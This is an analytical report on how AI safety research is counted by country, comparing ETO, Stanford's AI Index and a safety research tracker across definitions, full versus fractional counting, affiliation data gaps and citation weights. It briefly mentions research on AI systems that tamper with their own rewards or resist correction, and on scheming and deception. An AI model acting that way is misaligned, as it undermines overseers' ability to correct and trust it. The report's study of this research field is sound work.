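The security and safety category includes the terms "safety", "adversarial attack" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), but also "fraud detection" and "cybersecurity". The privacy terms include "differential privacy", and the transparency terms include "interpretability" and "causality". A paper can belong to several categories, so the category totals for 2025 add up to 1,756 although there were 1,521 papers.

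The published list doesn't contain "alignment", "deception", "jailbreak" or "reinforcement learning from human feedback", a common method of training chatbots on people's ratings. The search would find the invented paper on deceptive models only if its title or abstract also used a listed term such as "safety" or "interpretability".

Checking the results removes irrelevant papers but can't add ones that the search missed, so the method's precision is probably better than its recall. Stanford HAI classes only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES as responsible AI, though these are the two conferences that specialise in ethics and fairness. Some of the remaining papers must fall outside the four categories, but a search with high recall would surely find more than two thirds of FAccT.

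The tracker classifies papers with a language model instead of keywords. According to its write-up, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) assigns each paper to one of four classes. The safety class covers "frontier & misalignment" research, meaning work on the most capable models and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. The other three cover truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model also uses a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to each safety paper, and sorts the paper into one of 17 subdomains.

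Six of the subdomains contain 89% of the safety papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164), which is about supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. Much of what the public associates with AI risk falls in the small subdomains, such as testing for dangerous capabilities (55 papers), scheming and deception (34) and biological risks (three).

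The model assigns each paper only one class, so it has to separate safety from explainability. A study of how a language model works internally is likely to count as interpretability and therefore as safety. A study of how to explain a loan decision to a customer would more likely go into the class for reliability and explainability. The tracker's team acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy and publishes the model's reasoning so that readers can check individual papers. But the write-up doesn't include precision or recall, so the tracker's count can't be corrected the way ETO's can.

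| Topic | ETO | AI Index | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if judged relevant to frontier safety |
| Noisy or unfamiliar data | Yes | No keyword | Probably the reliability class |
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | Separate class, except interpretability |
| Bias and fairness | Yes, except pure theory | Yes | Separate class |
| Privacy | Mostly no | Yes | No subdomain |
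| Alignment | Yes | No keyword | Yes |
| Policy and governance | Mostly no | Data governance only | Yes |

### Why one share is flat and the other rises

At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the share of papers the AI Index classifies as responsible AI has stayed near 8% since 2019, while the share the tracker classifies as safety has risen from 0.3% to 8.3%. The shares differ partly because the AI Index includes fairness and privacy, but the two methods also produce different counts for safety itself. In 2019, the AI Index counted 162 papers on security and safety at its six conferences, and the tracker counted nine safety papers at its three. In 2025, the AI Index counted 641 and the tracker 744.

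Older research on attacks probably explains much of the gap in the early years. In the late 2010s, many researchers studied how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier, and a search for the term "adversarial attack" easily finds their papers. Adversarial robustness was the tracker's largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022, but the tracker found only 105 safety papers of any kind in those years, while the AI Index had 668 on security and safety. Even allowing for the three extra conferences, the tracker's language model must have put most of the older work on attacks into other classes. Few of those papers involved anything resembling today's frontier models.

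The AI Index probably misses some of the recent growth because it has no keyword for alignment training, the tracker's second-largest subdomain. Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches "run the risk of going stale".

The number of responsible-AI papers has grown a lot even though their share has stayed roughly flat, because the whole field has grown. The AI Index, which identifies these papers by keyword, counted 329 in 2019 and 1,521 in 2025, a 4.6-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of papers that the three big conferences accepted rose 4.5-fold.

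The tracker's increase is also partly real, since hardly anyone was testing language models for dangerous capabilities in 2019. But some of it may come from changes in wording. The language model is given only titles and abstracts, and a researcher who would have written "robustness" in 2019 has good reason to write "safety" now. Combining the tracker's safety, reliability and fairness classes would help to separate the two effects. If the combined share has also been flat since 2019, most of the increase is a shift within a wider field. If it has risen steeply, a larger share of machine learning research is now on these subjects.

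### Whether the definition decides Europe's rank

Europe seems to be relatively strong in topics that only the broad definitions include. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe specialises in explainable AI, and describes its leadership there as outsized "in relative terms". That doesn't necessarily mean Europe publishes the most papers on the subject. To use invented figures, if Europe wrote 15% of all NeurIPS papers and 20% of those on explainable AI, it would specialise in the subject, but another region could still publish twice as many papers on it. Praas and colleagues give no figures, and they don't say whether they count the United Kingdom as part of Europe.

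European countries also did well in ETO's 18 groups of papers on trustworthy AI. Most of their topics, such as fairness and privacy, are outside the tracker's safety class. A separate study of publications on responsible AI ranks the CNRS, France's national research centre, first among institutions.

A narrower definition would therefore probably lower continental Europe's share, but the size of the drop is unclear. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would sort the same set of papers by two definitions and count each country's papers under both. Germany ranks third in the Almanac and seventh in the AI Index, but those counts use different databases and years as well as different definitions.

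The United States and China provide a partial test. In the Almanac, the United States has 21% of the safety articles and China 12%. For autonomy, which covers self-driving technology and systems of cooperating agents, ETO gives China 19% and the United States 18%. Both comparisons use the same corpus and years, so the choice of subject can reverse the order of two countries.

The Almanac's counts limit how much a new definition of safety research could change Germany's rank. Germany would draw level with the United States only if the definition removed 78% of the American articles and none of the German ones, which no plausible definition would do. Germany could lose third place much more easily. It would fall behind the United Kingdom if it lost 5% of its articles, behind India if it lost 11%, and behind Canada if it lost 43%, assuming the other country lost none.

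A realistic change to the definition would remove articles from every country. If a narrower definition kept half of the American articles but only a third of the German ones, Germany's ratio to the United States would fall from 0.22 to 0.15. These proportions are invented, but they don't seem extreme for a country that does a lot of research on explainability and industrial reliability.

Narrow definitions also give more weight to recent years. In the tracker, 91% of the safety papers are from 2024 or later, so a national count based on it would depend almost entirely on recent output. If the recent fall in Europe's responsible-AI output also occurred in narrowly defined safety research, a narrow count would give the most weight to continental Europe's weakest recent years.

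### Broad or narrow

Choosing a definition means taking a side in a dispute about what the field is for. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue for a broad definition in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They object to the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. They think this idea can exclude researchers who approach safety from other angles and mislead the public about what the field does. They add that it may lead people who doubt the existential scenarios to resist safety measures in general.

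One review of mostly peer-reviewed research set out to show how wide the field already is. In November 2023, the reviewers searched two databases for articles that combined terms for AI with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and they followed the citation trail from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group of these papers dealt with noise and outliers in data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as systems that tamper with their own rewards or resist correction, and included the papers on existential risk.

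Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see AI safety as an extension of older safety engineering. Reliability is a central concern in aviation and nuclear power too, and methods for formally verifying AI systems come from the verification of ordinary software and hardware. They say they consider existential risk an important subject of research and don't want to play it down.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review is weaker evidence for this view than it first appears. One of its three search terms was "robust", which tends to bring up papers on noisy data. The search also predates the period that accounts for 91% of the tracker's safety papers. The review shows that peer-reviewed research was broad up to 2023, but the balance may well have changed since. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they missed many preprints and all discussion on forums such as LessWrong.

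The main argument for a narrow definition is that a count should match the concern behind it. A government that worries about losing control of advanced AI learns little from a total that includes methods for handling noisy data. Broad totals can also hide important changes. The AI Index's figure stayed flat at 8% while research on scheming and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

Even the tracker may be too broad for this purpose. Its team says some of the papers it counts are only vaguely relevant to realistic risks. They wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and that human judgements sometimes contradicted each other. A narrower count would therefore need many more hours of expert reading and still might not be reliable.

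A narrow definition can also favour the Anglophone hubs through its vocabulary. Terms such as "scheming" and "scalable oversight" spread mainly from research groups in and around the hubs. A team in Munich might study similar problems but call the work verification or human supervision, and a classifier trained on the hubs' terms could miss the team's papers.

Selecting papers by organisation makes this bias much stronger. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared safety research with ethics research in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. For ethics, they used the 1,770 papers in the proceedings of AIES and FAccT. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they took the 383 papers from their earlier review and added 1,397, mainly from individual researchers and a list of 35 laboratories and other groups.

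Most of the organisations on the list are American or British, including OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. The list includes a research group from Prague but no German or Swiss university. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge the risk of selection bias, which matters less here because they compare themes rather than countries. A national ranking made from their dataset would largely reflect where the listed organisations are based.

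Their comparison suggests a better way to handle the disputed papers. Ethics research concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, and safety research on anticipating risks from AI's capabilities, but both dealt with transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Transparency is closely related to explainable AI, Europe's speciality at NeurIPS. Counting these shared topics separately would let readers work out each country's position with and without them.

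## Assigning papers to countries and institutions

After a classifier identifies the safety papers, each one must be credited to countries and institutions. Switching from full to fractional counting would probably lower Germany's ratio to the United States by about a seventh. Revisions to the affiliation data have had larger effects. They probably explain much of the fall in ETO's American share from 40% to 21% over three releases, and something similar may explain the AI Index's finding that American output halved in 2025.

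### From an affiliation to a country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) assigns each author's organisation to the country listed for it in the Research Organization Registry. If the organisation has no entry there, ETO's software estimates the country. If that fails too, ETO assigns no country.

Because ETO uses full counting, it ignores how many of an article's authors come from each country and who led the work. If one author lists organisations in two countries, the article counts in full for both. ETO also treats any territory with its own international country code as a country, so Hong Kong can appear separately from China. ETO reported a European share with its first two releases on safety research, but the current Almanac does not include one.

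### Full and fractional counting

A hypothetical paper with four authors shows how much the counting method can matter. One author is at the Technical University of Munich, one at the Sorbonne and one at Oxford. The fourth lists both ETH Zurich and Stanford. Full counting credits Germany, France, the UK, Switzerland and the US with one paper each.

Fractional counting has several versions. One divides credit for the paper equally among its four authors, then splits the fourth author's quarter evenly between Switzerland and the United States. Another gives each of the five countries a fifth.

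| | Full | Fractional, by author | Fractional, by country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| France | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Switzerland | 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| United States | 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Sum of the countries | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Continental Europe as one region | 1 | 0.625 | 0.60 |

Fractional counts can be added up without counting a paper twice, so a European total is simply the sum of its countries.

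Fractional counting favours Europe on this paper because most of the authors work there, but across many papers it tends to put Europe at a disadvantage. ResearchBoard's *Research output by country* (2026) gives both counts for papers in all fields published on 24 November 2026.

| | Full | Fractional | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3,523 | 3,155 | 10% |
| United States | 2,470 | 1,963 | 21% |
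| United Kingdom | 883 | 583 | 34% |
| Germany | 718 | 490 | 32% |
| Italy | 485 | 338 | 30% |
| Spain | 442 | 316 | 29% |
| France | 406 | 251 | 38% |
| Netherlands | 283 | 169 | 40% |
| Poland | 253 | 196 | 23% |
| Switzerland | 223 | 134 | 40% |
| Sweden | 203 | 124 | 39% |

All eight continental countries lose more under fractional counting than the United States does, mainly because they are smaller. A paper by researchers in Boston and California counts as one US paper under either method, but a paper by researchers in Munich and Paris drops from one paper to half a paper for both Germany and France. Together, the eight countries have 22% more papers than the United States under full counting but only 3% more under fractional counting. Part of that change occurs because full counting includes a paper more than once in the combined total when it involves several of the eight.

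If safety research followed the same pattern, Germany's ratio to the United States in the Almanac would fall from 0.22 to 0.19, and Britain's from 0.21 to 0.17. These estimates are rough because they rest on one day's papers from every field, and machine learning may differ. Cross-border work is common in machine learning. Sallan (2026), in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, looked up the affiliations on 504 papers from that conference and found 780 paper-country pairs, or about 1.5 countries per paper.

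In *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015), the bibliometricians Ludo Waltman and Nees Jan van Eck recommended fractional counting for comparing countries and organisations. Their argument specifically concerns citation measures. Full counting credits a joint paper in full to every partner, and joint papers tend to attract more citations, so countries that collaborate a lot get inflated scores.

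For measuring output, full counting suits a funder who wants to know how many safety papers involved Europeans at all. Fractional counting is better for comparing how much two regions contributed, although it credits every author equally, however much work each did. That comparison is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether Europe is keeping up, so ETO's full counts probably make Germany and France look somewhat stronger beside the United States than they should.

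### Taking Britain out of Europe

The Emerging Technology Observatory found European authors on 19% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and American authors on 40%. Its figures for 2018 to 2023 were 18% for Europe and 30% for the United States. Both European figures very probably include British authors.

Subtracting the British share would remove too much, because some British articles also have continental authors. The current Almanac gives the United Kingdom 4%. Its share in the earlier data was probably a little higher, as the American share was, so 6% is a reasonable guess for 2018 to 2023. Continental Europe's share would then be between 12%, if no British article had a continental co-author, and 18%, if they all did. That is 40–60% of the American total.

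An older AI Index, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counted 298 European papers on responsible AI at the six conferences it covered in 2024, compared with 669 American and 268 Chinese ones. It also counted 67 British papers. Whether or not the 298 includes these, between 231 and 298 papers must have had a continental author, or 35–45% of the American number.

These two ranges are the closest thing to a published comparison of continental Europe with the United States. They are rough and cover different subjects. In both, the continent is well behind the United States but well ahead of any single European country, so comparing the United States with Germany alone makes Europe look smaller than it is.

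### Company offices

A paper from Google's Zurich office could count as Swiss or American. ETO's documentation lists "Google UK" and "AI Team - Google Research" among the names that authors use for Google, and its software tries to recognise such variants as the same organisation. If the software matches the Zurich office to an American registry entry, the paper doesn't count towards Switzerland's total. If it matches the office to a separate Swiss entry, the paper does count, but Google's total may be too low because ETO doesn't group branches under their parent organisation.

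The effect on the transatlantic comparison is small. The current Almanac attributes 363 articles over six years to Google, about 3% of the American total. Removing all of them from that total would raise Germany's ratio only from 0.22 to 0.23.

How company papers are assigned matters more when the gap between countries is small. The United Kingdom is 117 articles behind Germany, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so how its papers are assigned could decide which country is ahead. Switzerland has at most 931 articles, so an extra 100 from company offices in Zurich would noticeably raise its total.

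### Umbrella organisations

Rankings of institutions have a different weakness, because countries organise their research differently. The French CNRS leads the ranking in *Responsible AI* with 183 papers. Xidian University in China follows with 156 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 151. Carnegie Mellon has 122, Oxford 108 and Delft University of Technology 105.

*Responsible AI* suggests that national research bodies may rank highly because of national interest in the subject. A simpler explanation for the CNRS is that it runs most of its laboratories jointly with universities across France. Researchers in these laboratories often list both organisations, so the CNRS is credited with papers from many cities, while each university is credited only with its own. France has the leading institution but isn't among the study's five most productive countries, which are China, the United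 States, India, the United Kingdom and Germany.

The CNRS is also missing from a second ranking in the study, which covers 380 articles that use the phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible artificial intelligence". The University of Texas at Austin leads that list with 16 articles, and Umeå University in Sweden is third with 11. These counts are too small to support a ranking, but they show that first place in the larger set is weak evidence of French specialisation.

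National counts avoid this problem. An article that lists both the CNRS and the Sorbonne counts as one French article under ETO's rule, and would under fractional counting too. A ranking of universities and institutes is therefore a poor substitute for a count by country, particularly for France.

### Fellowships and research programmes

The AI Safety Research Tracker assigns credit to organisations differently. Its team searched papers for listed names, and a language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. The model then chose a primary organisation, presumably the one that led the work.

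The rules differ by type of organisation. A company is the primary organisation only if its authors led the paper, so one Google DeepMind author among several from universities isn't enough. A fellowship programme such as MATS can be the primary organisation even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. The team was deliberately lenient with non-corporate organisations, and says it therefore credited the Montreal institute Mila with some papers that Mila members only co-authored or mentored.

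The ranking of institutions depends on how papers are assigned. MATS narrowly leads Mila and Google DeepMind when each paper is assigned to its primary organisation. When a paper counts for every organisation whose staff appear on it, Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

The difference matters for Europe because fellowships attract people from elsewhere. A doctoral student at ETH Zurich might write a paper during a MATS fellowship, list only ETH as an affiliation and thank MATS at the end. ETO would count the paper as Swiss, while the tracker's team would credit MATS in Berkeley. Both choices are defensible, since ETH pays for the student's training and MATS may well have supplied the topic and the supervisor. But a map based on the tracker's organisation figures would place some continental research in California.

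### Papers without an affiliation

Some papers cannot be assigned to a country because their records contain no affiliation. This distorts the ratios between countries if the share of such papers differs between them. For example, if 30% of American articles and 15% of German ones had no country on record, a true ratio of 0.18 German articles per American article would appear as 0.22.

The gaps have recently grown in OpenAlex, one of the five sources behind ETO's corpus. In *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, Jahn (2025) checked more than 13 million articles from journals covered by Swedish library agreements. In the September 2025 data, 95% of the articles from 2023 had an institution on record, but the share fell to 61% for later articles. A new version, released that November, had institutions for only 54% of the 2025 articles. Across the whole set, it had nearly 1.3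 million fewer articles with an institution than the September data.

Jahn attributes the losses partly to publishers that don't share affiliations with Crossref, a registry that OpenAlex relies on, and partly to probable technical faults in OpenAlex. Elsevier's journals had the worst coverage, with an institution recorded for only 6.3% of their 2025 articles. When Jahn rechecked 500 of the incomplete Elsevier records in December, about a quarter had regained their affiliations.

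This gap probably lowers the count for continental Europe more than for the Anglophone hubs, because the hubs' safety researchers rely less on journals. It may have had only a limited effect on the current Almanac, which ends in 2024 and can draw on other sources. It could have a larger effect on the next release and on a European recount based on OpenAlex. For now, such a recount should either stop at 2023 or fill in the missing affiliations from the papers themselves.

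Missing affiliations on preprints have the opposite effect, and the data are improving. *Project Results From COMET* (Price, 2026) reports that the COMET team built its dataset of arXiv affiliations by training a small language model to extract them from the papers. Adding these affiliations to an existing count would probably raise the hubs' figures and might also recover many European preprints.

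### Why ETO's American share fell

ETO has released three sets of figures on safety research. Each covers six years and starts a year later than the one before.

| | First release | Second release | Current release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
| Articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 | About 56,000 (implied) |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| American articles | About 12,000 | About 13,500 | 11,829 |
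| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Chinese articles | About 3,600 | About 5,400 | 6,772 |
| European share | 19% | 18% | Not given |
| European articles | About 5,700 | About 8,100 | Not given |

The American article counts make it doubtful that the third row of figures shows the United States losing its lead. Between the second release and the current one, 2024 replaced 2018 in the period covered, and American researchers published considerably more in 2024. The American total should have risen, but it fell by about 1,700.

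This could be because the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) rebuilt its corpus in October 2025, bringing in new affiliation data and removing Web of Science. ETO has confirmed that the current Almanac uses the new affiliation data, but it hasn't said how much these changes affected the American count for AI safety.

According to the current Almanac, American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. If that growth was steady, replacing 2018 with 2024 should have added about 1,100 articles and brought the American total to roughly 14,600. The actual total is 19% lower. The same calculation for China gives a total of about 7,200, and the actual figure is only 6% lower. Losing Web of Science cut about 7% of the corpus fairly evenly across regions, so it could explain the whole Chinese shortfall but little more than a third of the American one. The new affiliation data are the most likely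 cause of the rest.

The organisation table supports the same conclusion. Google fell from first place in the second release to seventh in the current one, and Germany overtook the United Kingdom. The number of American institutions in the top ten fell from nine to seven, and the current top ten also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich. Replacing one year out of six would rarely change the table this much. A new matching method should also make a large difference for a company like Google, whose staff write its name in many different ways.

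The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is harder to explain. It came before the October 2025 change, and ETO's change log has no entry between the two releases that obviously explains it. The total grew by about 15,000 articles, but only 1,500 of these (10%) were American, compared with 40% of the earlier articles. Some of the fall may be real, since output has grown faster in Europe and much faster in China and India. But Europe and China together account for only about 4,200 of the additional articles. Many of the others probably have no country recorded, which would lower the American percentage even if American research had not changed.

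The American lead may still have changed. In the current release, which uses the same method for every year, German output grew about twice as fast as American output. This is much better evidence of a change than the fall from 40% to 21%, though it supports the more modest conclusion that Germany is catching up from a low starting point.

### The AI Index reversal

The 2026 AI Index shows an even more abrupt change. Stanford HAI's American count halves between 2024 and 2025, while its Chinese count rises from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls the reversal "sharp" but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations.

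That explanation is weak because China already led in overall volume before 2025, so its lead can't explain why the order changed that year. And because a paper can count for several countries, more Chinese papers wouldn't lower the American count.

The previous edition shows that Stanford HAI's country figures can change after publication.

| | 2024, from the 2025 edition | 2024, from the 2026 edition | 2025, from the 2026 edition |
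|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1,278 | 1,278 | 1,521 |
| United States | 669 | 788 | 394 |
| China | 268 | 322 | 812 |
| Germany | 80 | Not given | 68 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | Not given | 103 |
| Hong Kong | 46 | Not given | 98 |
| Singapore | 39 | Not given | 112 |

The total for 2024 is the same in both editions, but the American count is 18% higher in the newer one and the Chinese count is 20% higher. Stanford HAI must have changed how it assigned papers to countries or found affiliations it had missed. Its chapter on responsible AI doesn't mention the revision.

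The revision was also uneven. The older edition listed 3,158 American papers for 2019 to 2024. On the newer edition's map, no country has more than 3,900 for 2019 to 2025. Subtracting the newer figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves at most 2,718 American papers for 2019 to 2023, no more than 9% above the older figure for those years. Affiliations for the latest year may arrive late, in which case the 394 could rise in the next edition too. But late data would have to affect American papers far more than Chinese ones to produce a reversal this large.

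Sallan's figures for ICLR, one of the six conferences, offer a partial check. In 2025, the United States ranked first in these figures, followed by China, then the United Kingdom and Canada. Germany and France led among EU countries, and Sallan also singles out Switzerland's contribution. The sample covers all subjects, not just responsible AI, and its 504 papers must be a small part of the conference, since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 12,249 papers that year. The figures show no sign of an American collapse, though China could still lead in responsible AI across all six conferences.

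The most likely explanation seems to be that Chinese output really rose and that the affiliation data also had a fault or changed. The Almanac gives the rise some support, since it also shows Chinese safety output growing several times faster than American output. Only the AI Index shows American output halving.

Changes in the American count can distort comparisons with Europe because that count is the denominator. Germany's ratio to the United States rose from 0.12 in the older edition's figures for 2024 to 0.17 in 2025, although the German count fell from 80 to 68. If the United States had published 788 papers in 2025 as well, Germany's ratio would have been 0.09.

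The older edition's six-year total is safer to use because an error in one year affects it less. The United Kingdom ranks third in that edition with 485 papers, or 0.15 of the American total, compared with 0.26 for 2025 alone. Germany ranks lower, so its ratio can't be above 0.15. This makes the gap between the conferences and the Almanac's 0.22 more credible than the 2025 figures alone did, and the British ratio no longer appears higher at the conferences than in the Almanac.

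## Weighing papers by citations

A plain count gives an influential paper the same weight as one that nobody reads. ETO also publishes two measures based on citations, and continental Europe is further behind on both. Germany has 22% as many safety articles as the United States, but only 16% as many top-cited articles and 15% as many total citations. The wider gap may reflect better research, but it may also reflect the subject and age of the papers, a few very successful company papers, or readers' habit of citing work from certain countries.

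### The two weights

The first weight is the average number of citations per article. The second is the number of top-cited articles, which the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) defines as the 10% with the most citations in each publication year. The United States has 1,643 of these, or 30% of the total, so there are about 5,500 worldwide. That is about a tenth of the Almanac's 56,000 safety articles, so ETO is evidently ranking safety articles against each other rather than against all research.

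ETO doesn't publish the share of each country's articles that are top-cited. The shares below are calculated from its figures by dividing each country's number of top-cited articles by its total number of articles.

| | Citations per article | Top-cited articles | Share of articles that are top-cited | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 50.9 | 230 | 19.4% | ±2.3 points |
| United States | 48.1 | 1,643 | 13.9% | ±0.6 |
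| China | 35.5 | 916 | 13.5% | ±0.8 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 313 | 12.7% | ±1.3 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 264 | 10.2% | ±1.2 |
| Italy | 25.5 | 100 | 9.6% | ±1.8 |
| France | 32.0 | 99 or fewer | 8.5% or less | – |

The sampling error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the top-cited share and n the number of articles. This assumes that a country's articles are random draws from the research it might have produced, and it ignores errors in the classification or the affiliations. On this basis, the American lead over Germany (3.7 points, give or take 1.3) is far too large to be chance, and the British lead over Germany (2.5 points, give or take 1.8) probably isn't chance either. The American lead over the United Kingdom and the German lead over Italy could both be chance.

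Among the eight countries that appear in both of ETO's rankings, the United Kingdom has about an average share of top-cited articles, and Germany has a below-average share. The combined share for the eight is 12.7%. Germany looks average only when compared with 10%, which is roughly the share each country would have if citations had nothing to do with country. The combined share is higher than 10% partly because full counting inflates the scores of countries that collaborate a lot, and probably also because articles with no country on record attract fewer citations.

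The second weight also reverses the order of Germany and the United Kingdom. Germany has slightly more articles but 49 fewer top-cited ones. Germany, France and Italy together have 41% as many articles as the United States, but at most 28% as many top-cited articles.

The share of American articles that are top-cited has changed little, although the American share of all articles has fallen by nearly half. In ETO's first release, American authors had 40% of the articles and 58% of the top-cited ones, which means about 14.5% of American articles were top-cited. The figure was 14.7% in the second release and is 13.9% now. For European authors, very probably including British ones, the same calculation gives about 8% in the first release and 9% in the second.

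Europe also seems to have a smaller share of top-cited articles in safety research than in AI research as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the European share of top-cited AI articles at 19% and the American share at 36%. In the first safety release, the European share was 15% and the American share was 58%.

### Why the average shows a wider gap

American articles have 49% more citations than German ones on average, but are only 36% more likely to be top-cited. The gap between the United States and the United Kingdom shrinks even more, from 27% to 10%.

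A few papers receive most of the citations. In the 692 papers on AI bias examined in *Whose fairness?*, the mean is 93.5 citations and the median is 9. The three most cited papers have 14,541 citations between them, more than a fifth of the total. A paper with 5,000 citations can raise a country's average noticeably, but it adds only one to the country's count of top-cited papers.

ETO's figures imply that articles outside the top tenth average 17.9 citations for the United States, 15.9 for the United Kingdom, 14.7 for Germany and 14.2 for Italy. The American lead over Germany is therefore 22% for these articles. Top-cited articles account for 13.6 of the 15.8 citations that separate the two countries' overall averages.

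Google accounts for a good part of the American lead over Germany in citations per article. Its 363 articles average 199.5 citations, compared with 27.5 for the Technical University of Munich, Germany's most productive institution. Google's 119 top-cited articles average 540 citations. If all of Google's articles count as American, those 119 make up 1% of American articles and have 11% of American citations. Without Google, the American average would fall from 48.1 to 43.3, and the lead over Germany from 49% to 34%. The share of American articles that are top-cited would barely change, from 13.9% to 13.3%.

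Better coverage of the other companies would probably raise the American average again. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their work on safety and reliability than any of the six American universities in its sample.

Older papers have had longer to collect citations. The average doesn't adjust for this, but the top-cited measure does, because it compares papers from the same year. China's output has grown fastest of the countries in the table, so its articles are comparatively new. Its average is 26% below the American one, but its top-cited share is nearly the same. German output has also grown faster than American output, so Germany's average is probably lower partly because its papers are newer.

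*Towards a Sociology of Sociology* (2026) recommends the geometric mean for comparing nations. Citing earlier work by the bibliometrician Mike Thelwall, it calls the geometric mean more reliable for this purpose than the ordinary mean or percentiles. The geometric mean reduces the effect of extreme values. For example, three papers with 2, 8 and 500 citations have an ordinary mean of 170 but a geometric mean of 20. ETO publishes neither geometric means nor medians, so the top-cited share is the better of its two weights for comparison.

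### Controlling for topic and year

Researchers cite some topics much more than others. Field-normalised citation impact corrects for this by dividing each paper's citations by the average for papers on the same topic from the same year:

normalised impact = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

N is the number of papers from a country, cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i, and eᵢ is the world average for papers on the same topic from the same year. A score of 1 means that the country's papers are cited as often, on average, as comparable papers worldwide.

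Suppose two countries have each published 100 papers. Country A works mainly on attacks against language models, a popular topic, and published most of its papers in 2020. Country B works mainly on formal verification, which attracts fewer citations, and published most of its papers in 2024.

| Topic and year | World average | A: papers | A: citations per paper | B: papers | B: citations per paper |
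|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, 2020 | 80 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 88 |
| Attacks, 2024 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Verification, 2020 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Verification, 2024 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 5.5 |
| All papers | – | 100 | 48.5 | 100 | 20.4 |
| Normalised impact | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – | 1.1 |

Country A averages more than twice as many citations per paper as Country B, even though B's papers average 10% more in every row. Controlling for the year alone doesn't solve the problem. A still averages 70 citations to B's 44 among papers from 2020, and 16.3 to 10.2 among papers from 2024. ETO's top-cited measure has this weakness because it compares a paper on verification with every other safety paper from the same year.

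Nobody seems to have published field-normalised citation figures by country for AI safety. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 Scopus papers that mention "AI safety" or "safe AI". It reports 3,971 citations and an h-index of 32, meaning that 32 of the papers have at least 32 citations each. Neither figure adjusts for topic or year.

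The study of AI bias research comes closer. The median number of citations per paper ranges from 13 for general work on fairness to 2.5 for fairness in graph-based methods, and countries differ in which topics they work on. The United States is strongest in general fairness, the topic with the highest median. Yet even without any adjustment, the typical American paper isn't ahead. The American median is 13, compared with 21 for Canada, 19 for Austria, 17 for Spain and 14 for the United Kingdom. Some of these medians rest on only a few papers, but they are a reason not to assume that the American lead in average citations extends to typical papers.

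It isn't clear whether normalisation would raise or lower continental Europe's standing in safety research. Explainable AI, Europe's speciality at NeurIPS, is a popular subject and may not be cited slowly, but German work on industrial reliability could well be. Someone could find out by sorting the safety papers labelled in ETO's overlay into topics and using OpenAlex's citation data.

Normalising would not remove the effect of collaboration. *Bibliometric Analysis of Scientific Publications on Blockchain Research and Applications* (2025) ranks countries by a normalised score, with Israel first (5.52) and Lebanon second (4.34). Most of its top ten are small countries or regions where a relatively high proportion of papers are international collaborations. Australia's first place in the table of safety research may have a similar cause. Combining normalisation with fractional counting would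 reduce this effect.

### Whether location affects citations

Papers on the same topic may attract different numbers of citations depending on where their authors work. The most relevant evidence comes from research on language technology, a field close to AI safety. In *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research*, Rungta, Singh and colleagues (2022) collected about 70,000 papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, and counted how often they cited each other. Software extracted the authors' countries from the text and matched the hand-assigned countries for 84.5% of the 1,000 papers checked.

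They then compared papers from the same conference or journal, assuming these were of roughly similar quality. The American median citation count was above the overall median at all 13 venues, the British at ten and the German at six. The Chinese and Indian medians were below it at every venue. They also grouped papers by ten common phrases in their titles, such as "sentiment analysis". The American median was above the overall median for all ten topics and the British for five. On sentiment analysis, 82 American papers had a median of 7 citations and 65 Chinese papers had a median of 4.

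For Germany, six venues out of 13 is about what we would expect without any disadvantage, so the finding is mainly of an American advantage. It doesn't show that readers favour papers because they have American addresses. Rungta and colleagues controlled for venue and topic separately but not together, and their comparisons don't hold publication year constant, which counts against countries whose output is recent. American papers may also have been better than others at the same venue. The researchers say they did not study causes.

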